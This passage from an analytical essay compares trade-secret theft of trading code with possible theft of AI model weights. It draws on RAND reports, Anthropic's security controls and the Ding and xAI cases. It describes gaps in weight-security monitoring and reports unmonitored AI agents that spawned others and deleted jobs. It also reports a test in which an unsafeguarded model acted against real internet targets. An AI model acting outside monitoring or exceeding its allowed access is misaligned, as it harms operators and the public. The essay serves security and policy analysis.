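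Other defendants also faced consequences apart from prison. Pu left finance and taught programming to children in Massachusetts while he waited for his sentence, and Citadel's civil suit continued alongside the prosecution. Ho's bail terms have kept One R Squared from trading for nearly two years, which could ruin the firm even if the jury acquits him.

### Whether prosecution deters

Prosecutors in Pu's case asked for at least 87 months in prison, partly to warn other engineers. They argued that sentences below the guidelines had not "sufficiently deterred" people from stealing trade secrets. Ernest Chan, a veteran quantitative trader, told Dolmetsch that Ho's case would make quants "less cavalier" about taking intellectual property to another firm.

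Michael Lewis's reporting gives them some support. He wrote that Wall Street programmers routinely took their code until Aleynikov went to jail, which suggests that the case changed what people thought was acceptable. But this is one writer's account of a secretive industry, and Lewis was sympathetic to Aleynikov. Programmers may also have kept taking code but become less willing to talk about it.

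The dates of later thefts suggest that Aleynikov's prosecution did not deter some engineers. Agrawal printed hundreds of pages after Aleynikov's arrest. Pu copied Company A's code the month after a federal grand jury indicted Aleynikov, and he was trading on Citadel's data in August 2011, while Aleynikov was serving an eight-year sentence. Newman began downloading files about a year after the Clarification Act closed the legal gap that had freed Aleynikov. According to Two Sigma, Kang Gao looked up court cases about people who had stolen trade secrets. If so, he knew that prosecution was possible, though he may have been trying to find out whether his own conduct was illegal.

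These examples show that the threat of prison did not stop everyone. They can't show how many engineers considered copying code and decided against it, because those people never appear in court records. They also don't support the prosecutors' argument for longer terms, since Pu went on using Citadel's data after a judge had sentenced Aleynikov to 97 months in prison.

The chance of getting caught may deter theft more than the length of the sentence, because an engineer who expects to escape detection has little reason to care whether the penalty is 18 months or 87. Pu apparently expected to hide his theft, since he encrypted his work computer and later lied to Citadel about what he had copied. His copy of Company A's code went unnoticed for a year and a half.

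Prosecution could also change how people take secrets without reducing how much they take. An engineer who has read about these cases might leave the files behind and rebuild a signal from memory. Owners would still benefit somewhat, because nobody can memorise half a million lines of infrastructure code.

Better evidence would come from the firms' own monitoring records. A fall in attempts to copy code after a well-known conviction, at firms whose monitoring had not changed, would be a good sign of deterrence. Trading firms have little reason to publish such records, since doing so would show competitors and employees what their security systems can detect.

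## How trading code and model weights compare as things to steal

The trading cases can teach an AI company something only if its model weights resemble trading code in the ways that made the code worth stealing and easy to take. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Both are small for their value, so one person can carry off what a large team built.
2. Insiders can reach both in the course of their work.
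3. Both work away from their owner, so a copy is worth having.
4. The owner still has the original afterwards and may not notice the theft.

If all four are true, AI companies should expect thefts much like Aleynikov's and Agrawal's. Weights are probably more useful than trading code to whoever steals them, but they are much bigger, and a company can more easily keep its employees from getting the file itself.

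*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the main earlier analysis of weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from ordinary hacking to bribing an employee. The report concentrates on weights because one file contains the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. It sets out five levels of security, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last, but only the top three are designed to stop insiders. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

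### Size

Half a million lines of code takes up little space. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026). The tool runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to the model, so the leak did not include any weights. VentureBeat (2026) put the code at about 512,000 lines in a 59.8-megabyte file. According to the security company Trend Micro, the file also contained other material, so the code alone was smaller. Aleynikov took a similar number of lines, and his two main uploads came to about 17.5 megabytes after compression.

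A file of a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. RAND wrote in 2024, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, that leading models already reached terabytes, so one terabyte is a cautious figure for a large model. A file that size is nearly 17,000 times as large as the Claude Code file and about 57,000 times as large as Aleynikov's uploads.

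| | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov's two main uploads | 17.5 megabytes | 1.4 seconds | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| The Claude Code file | 59.8 megabytes | 4.8 seconds | 8 minutes |
| A large model's weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |

The last column shows transfer times if a company limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, a hundredth of the speed of many home connections. Someone stealing weights would have to keep the transfer going unnoticed for three months, while Aleynikov would still have finished before his leaving party. Storing each weight less precisely would shrink the file, but even a quarter of a terabyte is more than 4,000 times the size of the Claude Code file.

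Anthropic uses this difference as a defence. In May 2025 it announced "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusually large flows. The company called these controls preliminary and hoped to reach limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected.

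Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The limits also don't stop someone from copying weights to a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte and fit in a pocket, so a company has to control physical access to the machines as well. Société Générale left a similar gap when it stopped people from copying code to disks but let Agrawal print it. Printing a model with a trillion weights would be impractical, because at a thousand numbers to the page it would fill a billion pages.

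Model weights are still small for their value. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and either model's weights would probably fit on a few drives. But trading code is worth far more per megabyte. If a newcomer needed $10 million to build a high-frequency trading system, Aleynikov's upload was worth more than $500,000 per megabyte. Based on its training cost, GPT-4 comes to at most $78 per megabyte if its weights filled at least a terabyte. Both figures are crude, because Aleynikov did not take the whole system and the training cost leaves out years of research. Even so, the gap is several thousandfold, which explains why a thief could get the code past a monitoring system much more easily.

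### Access

A developer has to read source code to change it, so Goldman could hardly have kept its code from the people who wrote it. AI researchers can often do their work without a copy of the model's weights. They may want the model's answers or measurements of what happens inside it, which a program can supply while the weights stay on a server.

RAND concluded that most uses of weights don't require free access to the whole file. It recommended interfaces that let authorised staff work with a model but make it hard to copy. It also advised companies to keep fewer copies, on a small number of monitored systems, and to let fewer people reach them. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company sharply cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would make this disagreement matter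 less, because hundreds of people could use a model while only a few could copy it.

Trading firms can also restrict access to their code, up to a point. Société Générale kept DQS's code from Agrawal until it promoted him, and an AI company could make similar exceptions. Some of the engineers who maintain the servers, move the files and write the software that runs the model will probably also be able to reach the weights directly. RAND warned that thieves can still succeed against strong security if the company has left a less secure copy elsewhere.

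Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten main controls that protect its model weights. A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights. Only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold the weights, and staff computers run only software that the company has approved in advance. Employees with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Other controls stop anyone from saving weights to storage that the company doesn't control.

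The approval rule is a real obstacle to an insider acting alone, especially one with no good reason to ask for the file. It is weaker against someone who has a good reason, as Agrawal did once he was trading with DQS.

According to a security commentator's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its measures protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not "sophisticated insiders" or the most capable state attackers. The February report defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request access for a limited time.

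At their own firms, Aleynikov and Agrawal would both have met the equivalent definition. This means Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop the employees most like the defendants in the trading cases, though its controls may still stop some of them. The company says no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard, and it expects the task to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Outsiders can't judge how large the gaps are, partly because the public version of the August report leaves out caveats about six of the ten controls.

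### What a thief can do with a copy

Someone who steals trading code also needs exchange connections, live market data, money to trade with and people to maintain the system. Yihao Pu lacked some of these and lost money even with Citadel's data.

RAND named only two other things that someone with a model's weights would need to run it: enough computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. In 2024 it estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Free software for running large models is widely available. A terabyte of weights won't run on an ordinary laptop, but a thief would need far fewer chips to run the model than its owner needed to train it.

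A stolen model is therefore much closer to a finished product than stolen trading code is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the holder of a weights file can run and adapt the model without further research. Running a large commercial service would be harder, because it would need many more chips and would draw attention. But someone who wanted the model for private use could start at once, whereas Teza still had to build most of a trading firm around whatever Aleynikov brought.

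The thief would also escape restrictions that aren't built into the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 has a broader set of filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, because the extra filters would stay on Anthropic's servers.

Trading code and weights also lose value in different ways. Trading signals become less predictive as markets change, but a model can answer the same question just as well five years later with the same weights, although it will lack information about recent events unless it can look them up.

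The advantage of having a particular model falls when others can build one as good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a given model takes an eighth of the original computing power after two years. A thief who wants to compete with the owner therefore has limited time to do so, as does someone who steals a trading signal. For a thief who wants help with one task, the model stays useful for as long as it can do that task, even if better models exist.

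Sharing also affects the two assets differently. A trading signal earns less when others trade on it, so a thief has a good reason to keep it secret. A thief could publish a model's weights and the model would still work as well for him as before, but the owner could not get all the copies back.

### Noticing the theft

An AI company has a better chance than a trading firm of catching a thief during the transfer, because model weights are so large. Goldman took about three weeks to notice Aleynikov's much smaller uploads. A terabyte leaving a system that rarely sends out large files should set off an alarm within hours, if someone is monitoring that system.

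Companies do not always monitor everything they mean to. The August report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, describes an Anthropic employee whose use of AI the company did not log. The employee gave an AI agent a broad task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. Nobody stole anything, and this monitoring was for AI agents rather than large file transfers, but someone who only copied files would not have caused the deletions that alerted the company.

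To close such gaps, Anthropic set a goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. It plans to have AI search these records for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. Some trading firms had evidence of a theft but acted on it late, which suggests that reading records faster might help more than collecting extra data.

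Once a copy has been taken, an AI company is less likely than a trading firm to notice. A trading firm may see its profits fall, as Jane Street and Headlands say theirs did. If someone steals a model and uses it privately, the owner may lose no customers and see no change in its accounts, so it could go years without reason to suspect a theft.

If a thief offers a stolen model to other people, the owner may recognise it by its behaviour. Models have habits of phrasing and make characteristic mistakes, so the owner could put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Similar answers would not prove that the weights were stolen, because a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and the new model may pick up many of the same habits. Citadel feared that its signals could be copied in a similar way from the numbers they produced.

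Distillation also avoids the size problem. Anthropic's August report counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts from a model and a second model trained on them becomes noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. That much text is tiny compared with a weights file. Anthropic replaces some of its model's reasoning with summaries to make the transcripts less useful for distillation.

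The best proof of theft would be the stolen file itself. In Richard Ho's case, which involves code, an examiner has to argue about whether two programmers would both have stopped after 15 threes. Matching model weights would be stronger evidence, because two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they behave alike, so billions of matching numbers could hardly be a coincidence. Further training would change the numbers, though probably not enough to hide their origin unless it was very extensive. But the owner has to obtain the other file first, just as prosecutors had to obtain One R Squared's code before they could compare it with Headlands'.

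RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time and could not be recovered. It cited reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those leaks became known because the models appeared in public. As with the trading cases, the count leaves out thefts that nobody noticed.

People can use a model without authorisation and without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got hold of a key that let them use several of its models, including an early version of Mythos, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic dealt with the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never had the weights. Anthropic could cut them off because the model was still running on computers it could control, which it could not do to someone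 with a copy of the weights.

### State buyers and harm to the public

Besides competitors, AI companies have to worry about foreign governments, which can spend far more than a hedge fund and can threaten people as well as pay them. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes extortion and getting an agent hired. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years.

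RAND's highest level of security would keep weights on completely isolated networks except when customers were using the model. In a May 2026 update to its roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, a period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If both are right, the most valuable models may for a time lack the protection that RAND thought they would need.

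Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies were recruiting people from US intelligence agencies. The head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, told the press that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in that warning, but the hiring suggests that AI companies take the threat seriously too.

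Stealing weights could also become more tempting as companies close off other ways to misuse a model. Anthropic's August report argues that the company's stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model through its service, so the weights become relatively more attractive. Trading firms face less of this pressure because they never offered outsiders any use of their signals.

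Theft of trading code mostly hurts the owner and its investors, while stolen weights could harm people who have no connection with the company. Anthropic introduced its stricter protections in 2025 partly because it could not rule out that its newest model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A thief could run such a model without the filters that block those requests.

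A British government test suggests that stolen model weights could be dangerous to outsiders even if the thief had no wish to attack them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed the normal safeguards from Mythos 5 and deliberately given it internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The test can't show how often a thief's copy would do the same.

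### Training methods

The closest thing to trading code at an AI company is probably its knowledge of how to train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", which can be anything from a better model design to a new way of preparing data. Some insights require tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts at their workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

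Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a secret as small as a training method. Access is also harder to restrict, because many researchers and engineers have to understand the method before they can use or improve it. Like a short trading signal, it may be in a document, in the code and in several people's heads at once.

A hidden microphone could pick up someone explaining how an AI company's next model will work, though it could not record a terabyte of weights. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta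 and Croxton, 2026) thought the case showed why AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access.

A stolen training method is worth little to someone without enough chips, data and skilled engineers, just as a stolen order book builder is worth little to someone without a trading firm. To a competitor that has those resources, the method could be worth more than the weights of any single model, because the competitor could use it in every model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made each of their own later models much more useful.

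Some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years. The 12 months of paid leave that G-Research imposed on Pierre Allain would be long enough to protect the first kind of secret but not the second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put more weight on dividing up information so that no employee knows everything, as Citadel did with its code. Strict divisions would considerably hinder an AI company, because its researchers often have to combine ideas from different projects. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that stronger protection was needed and that it would have drawbacks, but disagreed about when the benefits would outweigh them.

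## How the law from the code cases applies to model weights

An AI company whose employee copied its weights would rely on the same laws that prosecutors used against Aleynikov and Agrawal. No US court appears to have applied those laws to stolen weights yet, so any account of how they would apply has to be based on the trading cases and the wording of the statutes.

Suppose an AI company in California has two models. Customers pay to send questions to its commercial model over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Its internal model is stronger, and the company uses it only for its own research and programming, with no plan to offer it to anyone. An engineer copies the weights of both models to a private cloud account, intending to take them to a competitor.

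| Legal test | Commercial model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Yes, if the company guards the weights | Yes, on the same condition |
| Section 1832 until December 2012 | Probably covered | In the same doubt as Goldman's system |
| Section 1832 now | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| "Goods" under the NSPA | No, because the copy is electronic | No, because the copy is electronic |
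| "Tangible reproduction" under New York law | Yes, once the engineer saves the file | Yes, once the engineer saves the file |

### Whether weights are a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret covers almost any technical information, so weights can qualify even though they are a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The trade secret that Yihao Pu pleaded guilty to copying from Citadel also consisted of numbers, which the firm's signals had produced and which couldn't run anything by themselves.

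Selling access to the commercial model doesn't disclose the secret, because customers see its answers but not its weights. A competitor could use distillation to train an imitation on those answers, but the imitation would have different weights. A very good imitation would make the original weights less valuable without making them public.

Weights that a company publishes for anyone to download are not secret. If another company trains a published model further and keeps the new weights to itself, they can be secret, much as Goldman's private changes to open-source files could be. The defence would then want to know how much the extra training had changed.

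The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the weights. The nearest test so far is the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took documents about the company's AI computers. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still convicted him. A company that lets only a few people copy its weights, and requires a second employee to approve each request, would have a much easier case. Anthropic's admission that its controls may not stop sophisticated insiders shouldn't count against it, since hardly any secret would qualify if the owner had to stop every possible thief.

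Prosecutors would also avoid two problems in a weights case that they face in code cases. Richard Ho's lawyers complained that they did not know which code he was accused of stealing, but prosecutors could identify a weights file exactly by its digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Engineers accused of taking code can also claim that they rebuilt it from memory or general skill, which they could not credibly say of a trillion numbers.

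### The internal model before and after 2012

Until the Clarification Act, section 1832 covered only a secret connected to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The commercial model would probably have met that test, because people across the country pay to use it. A defence lawyer could have argued that the company sells answers, which are a service, and that the old wording mentioned only products.

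The internal model would have raised the same doubt as Goldman's trading system. The company doesn't sell or license the model and isn't preparing to, and the model may be worth more because no competitor has it. If prosecutors had named the model itself as the product, the Second Circuit's Aleynikov ruling would have supported an acquittal, even if training it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

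Prosecutors might have avoided this by naming a different product, as the Second Circuit did in Agrawal's case when it treated the traded securities as the product. If the internal model wrote code and training examples for the commercial model, it helped make something the company sold. That is a closer connection than Société Générale's code had to shares issued by other companies, and it might have satisfied even Judge Pooler, who dissented in Agrawal's case because she thought a secret had to help make the product. But if the company used the internal model only to answer its employees' questions, prosecutors would have had no such product to name.

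Section 1832 now covers a secret related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. The commercial model is part of such a service. The company also uses the internal model in commerce when it builds things with that model and sells them across state lines. The argument that an in-house tool isn't a "product" would be as weak here as it is for trading code, and prosecutors could name the commercial model instead.

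Theft of an experimental model would be harder to prosecute. A company might train a model to be deceptive, study it for a month and then delete it, without meaning to use it in its business. Prosecutors would have to argue that its weights relate to the commercial models that the research is supposed to make safer. Judge Raggi's broad reading of "related to" in the Agrawal appeal would allow that argument, but Judge Pooler's might not.

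Section 1831, which covers theft for a foreign government, has never required a link to a product. Before 2012, taking an internal model's weights for a foreign intelligence service would therefore have been a federal crime, even if taking them for a competitor might not have been.

### Goods, tangible copies and copyright

The engineer's upload would not violate the NSPA, at least under the Second Circuit's reading, because he took no physical object from the company. The Aleynikov court did not decide whether the Act covers someone who walks out with one of the company's own drives. That question would matter more for weights than it did for code, because nobody can carry a large model home on paper.

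New York's law on secret scientific material would fit better. It covers records of a technical process or formula, and weights are the numerical part of a very long formula. After Aleynikov's case, a saved copy should count as a tangible reproduction, even if it is on a cloud company's drive. But the engineer in this example works in California, so New York prosecutors would need some connection to their state.

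It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The Copyright Act protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result, and a lawyer could argue that weights fit this definition. But a work also needs a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by an AI system. Engineers choose a model's design, training data and training settings, but an automatic process then sets each weight. The company could argue that these choices make its engineers the authors. That argument looks weak because choosing how to run a process is different from writing its output. No US court seems to have ruled on it.

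Whether copyright protects model weights would matter most if a thief published them. Publication can permanently destroy a trade secret, but a copyright owner could still demand that websites take the copies down. Copyright wouldn't make the weights stolen goods, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in Dowling v. United States, a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records.

### What Ding took from Google

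Ding was the first person a jury convicted of economic espionage involving AI. He joined Google in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. The secrets he took covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The documents described how to build machines that can train large models, but they did not contain any model's weights.

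Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets. The method resembles Agrawal's use of Word documents, and it would not work for a file of a trillion weights.

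Ding's personal account was with Google Cloud, so the copies may have stayed on Google's machines until he downloaded them. That didn't help him, because he controlled the account as a customer and Google could no longer treat the files in it as its own.

By June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was still working for Google, and once asked a former intern to swipe Ding's badge at its offices while Ding was in China.

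Google shut Ding out of its network in late 2023 after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in China. He had finished uploading the files more than six months earlier. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his personal computer.

A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 for theft alone. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* of February 2025 added economic espionage, charging each of seven categories of secrets once under section 1832 and once under section 1831. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

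### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Under section 1831, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his offence would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Helping a company is not enough merely because it is in China. Ding argued before trial that a government must also have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the text contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. A thief who means to help a foreign government can therefore commit economic espionage without ever speaking to an official.

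Prosecutors relied on what Ding did in the second half of 2023, when he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing power up to the international level. They also said he intended to help two state-controlled bodies develop a supercomputer and custom chips. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that for months Ding had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

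The dates were the main difficulty. Ding had finished uploading the documents by April or May 2023, and the evidence about the Chinese government dated from September onwards. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer the earlier intention from the later one. Prosecutors pointed to the December download, which came after the talent-plan application. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had "already stole" to another device was a second theft. Chhabria later added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

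On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* that the judge called the case a rare one in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence.

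Chhabria's point about the dates is strong. His point about making money is more open to argument, because someone who plans to sell a government a supercomputer knows that the government would normally benefit, even if he cares only about the price. But Ding's plans were vague, and the judge thought him incapable of getting his start-up going. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), a commentary by two lawyers, names both his ineptitude and the timing as weaknesses in the proof of intent.

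Prosecutors might have solved the timing problem by focusing on possession. Section 1831, like section 1832, has a paragraph that covers possessing a secret one knows is stolen, and the indictment cited it. Agrawal's jury could convict him even if he decided to misuse the bank's code only after taking it home, because he still had the pages. Ding still had Google's documents when he applied to the talent plan. But the prosecutors told Chhabria that they had focused on the uploading and downloading.

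The Second Circuit upheld a conviction on stronger evidence in 2024. Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, had started two businesses in China and sought partnerships and money from government bodies and universities, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to 24 months in prison. Like Chhabria, the Second Circuit held that a foreign government need not have coordinated the theft. Zheng had approached the state for support, and a conspiracy is an agreement that can last for years, so prosecutors didn't have to link his intent to a particular upload.

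Cases against the foreign beneficiary can be even harder. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reported that in July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries.

### Ding's sentence and the two appeals

The seven theft convictions stood. In June, Chhabria had refused Ding a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that he uploaded the documents to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). Section 1832 required no further proof about whom he meant to benefit.

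Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors couldn't show he meant to cause one, the same argument that had worked for Pu. They said the guidelines therefore recommended zero to six months, and asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

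Ding has appealed his theft convictions, and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage verdicts. An appeals court can reinstate a jury's verdict after a judge sets it aside, as New York's courts did in Aleynikov's case.

The US government has also acted outside the courts. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions can reach a thief's backers without a trial, but they have little effect on a company that does no business with the United States.

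### xAI and Xuechen Li

In 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. According to Heise's *No plausible claim*, xAI says Li admitted stealing its entire source code, and the company asked the court to stop him from working at OpenAI. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a final ruling on whether he was liable.

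xAI has lost a related lawsuit against OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed it in February 2026, because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI. She suggested that xAI might have a claim against a couple of the employees. xAI revised its complaint, and in June she dismissed it again, this time without another chance to amend. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

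xAI had complained that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects. Lin considered this a routine part of hiring, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported, and worried that employers would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they asked candidates about earlier work. Tower went well beyond that with Agrawal when it promised him a fifth of the profits from a copy of his bank's system. A company that wanted a competitor's weights would find it harder to hide behind an ordinary interview, because no question about a candidate's experience calls for a terabyte file.

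### Intent in a case about weights

No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to accuse an insider of copying an AI company's weights. In the closest recent arrest at a leading developer, which doesn't concern weights, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device that the company found in a conference room. A judge ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his money and his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

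| | What he took | For whom | What the other side had to prove about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov | Trading code, mostly infrastructure | Teza, according to prosecutors | Federal theft charge: to benefit someone other than Goldman, and to harm Goldman or know he would. New York: to appropriate the use of the code |
| Agrawal | Code for two trading strategies | Tower | To benefit someone other than the bank, and to harm the bank or know he would |
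| Ding | Documents on AI chips and computing systems | Himself and his start-up; prosecutors also said the Chinese government | Theft: to benefit someone other than Google, and to harm Google or know he would. Espionage: to benefit a foreign government, or know he would |
| Li | Source code, according to xAI | xAI suspected OpenAI | No criminal intent, because the case is civil |

An engineer who copies weights for a competitor would be in much the same position as Agrawal, and the job offer would be the main evidence of intent. If the buyer is a foreign state, prosecutors would want messages between the engineer and its agents from before the copying. Ding's case suggests that without such messages, prosecutors should also charge the engineer with theft and tell the jury clearly that he still possessed the weights when he turned to the foreign government.

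The trading cases are less helpful when someone publishes weights on principle, perhaps because he thinks powerful AI should belong to everyone. Trading signals give nobody that motive. Section 1832 requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and he could say he didn't want anyone to make money. Prosecutors would answer that he knew other companies would run the model without paying to train it. That is a good argument if he expected businesses to use the weights, but prosecutors would still have to convince a jury that he intended this benefit and did not merely foresee it.
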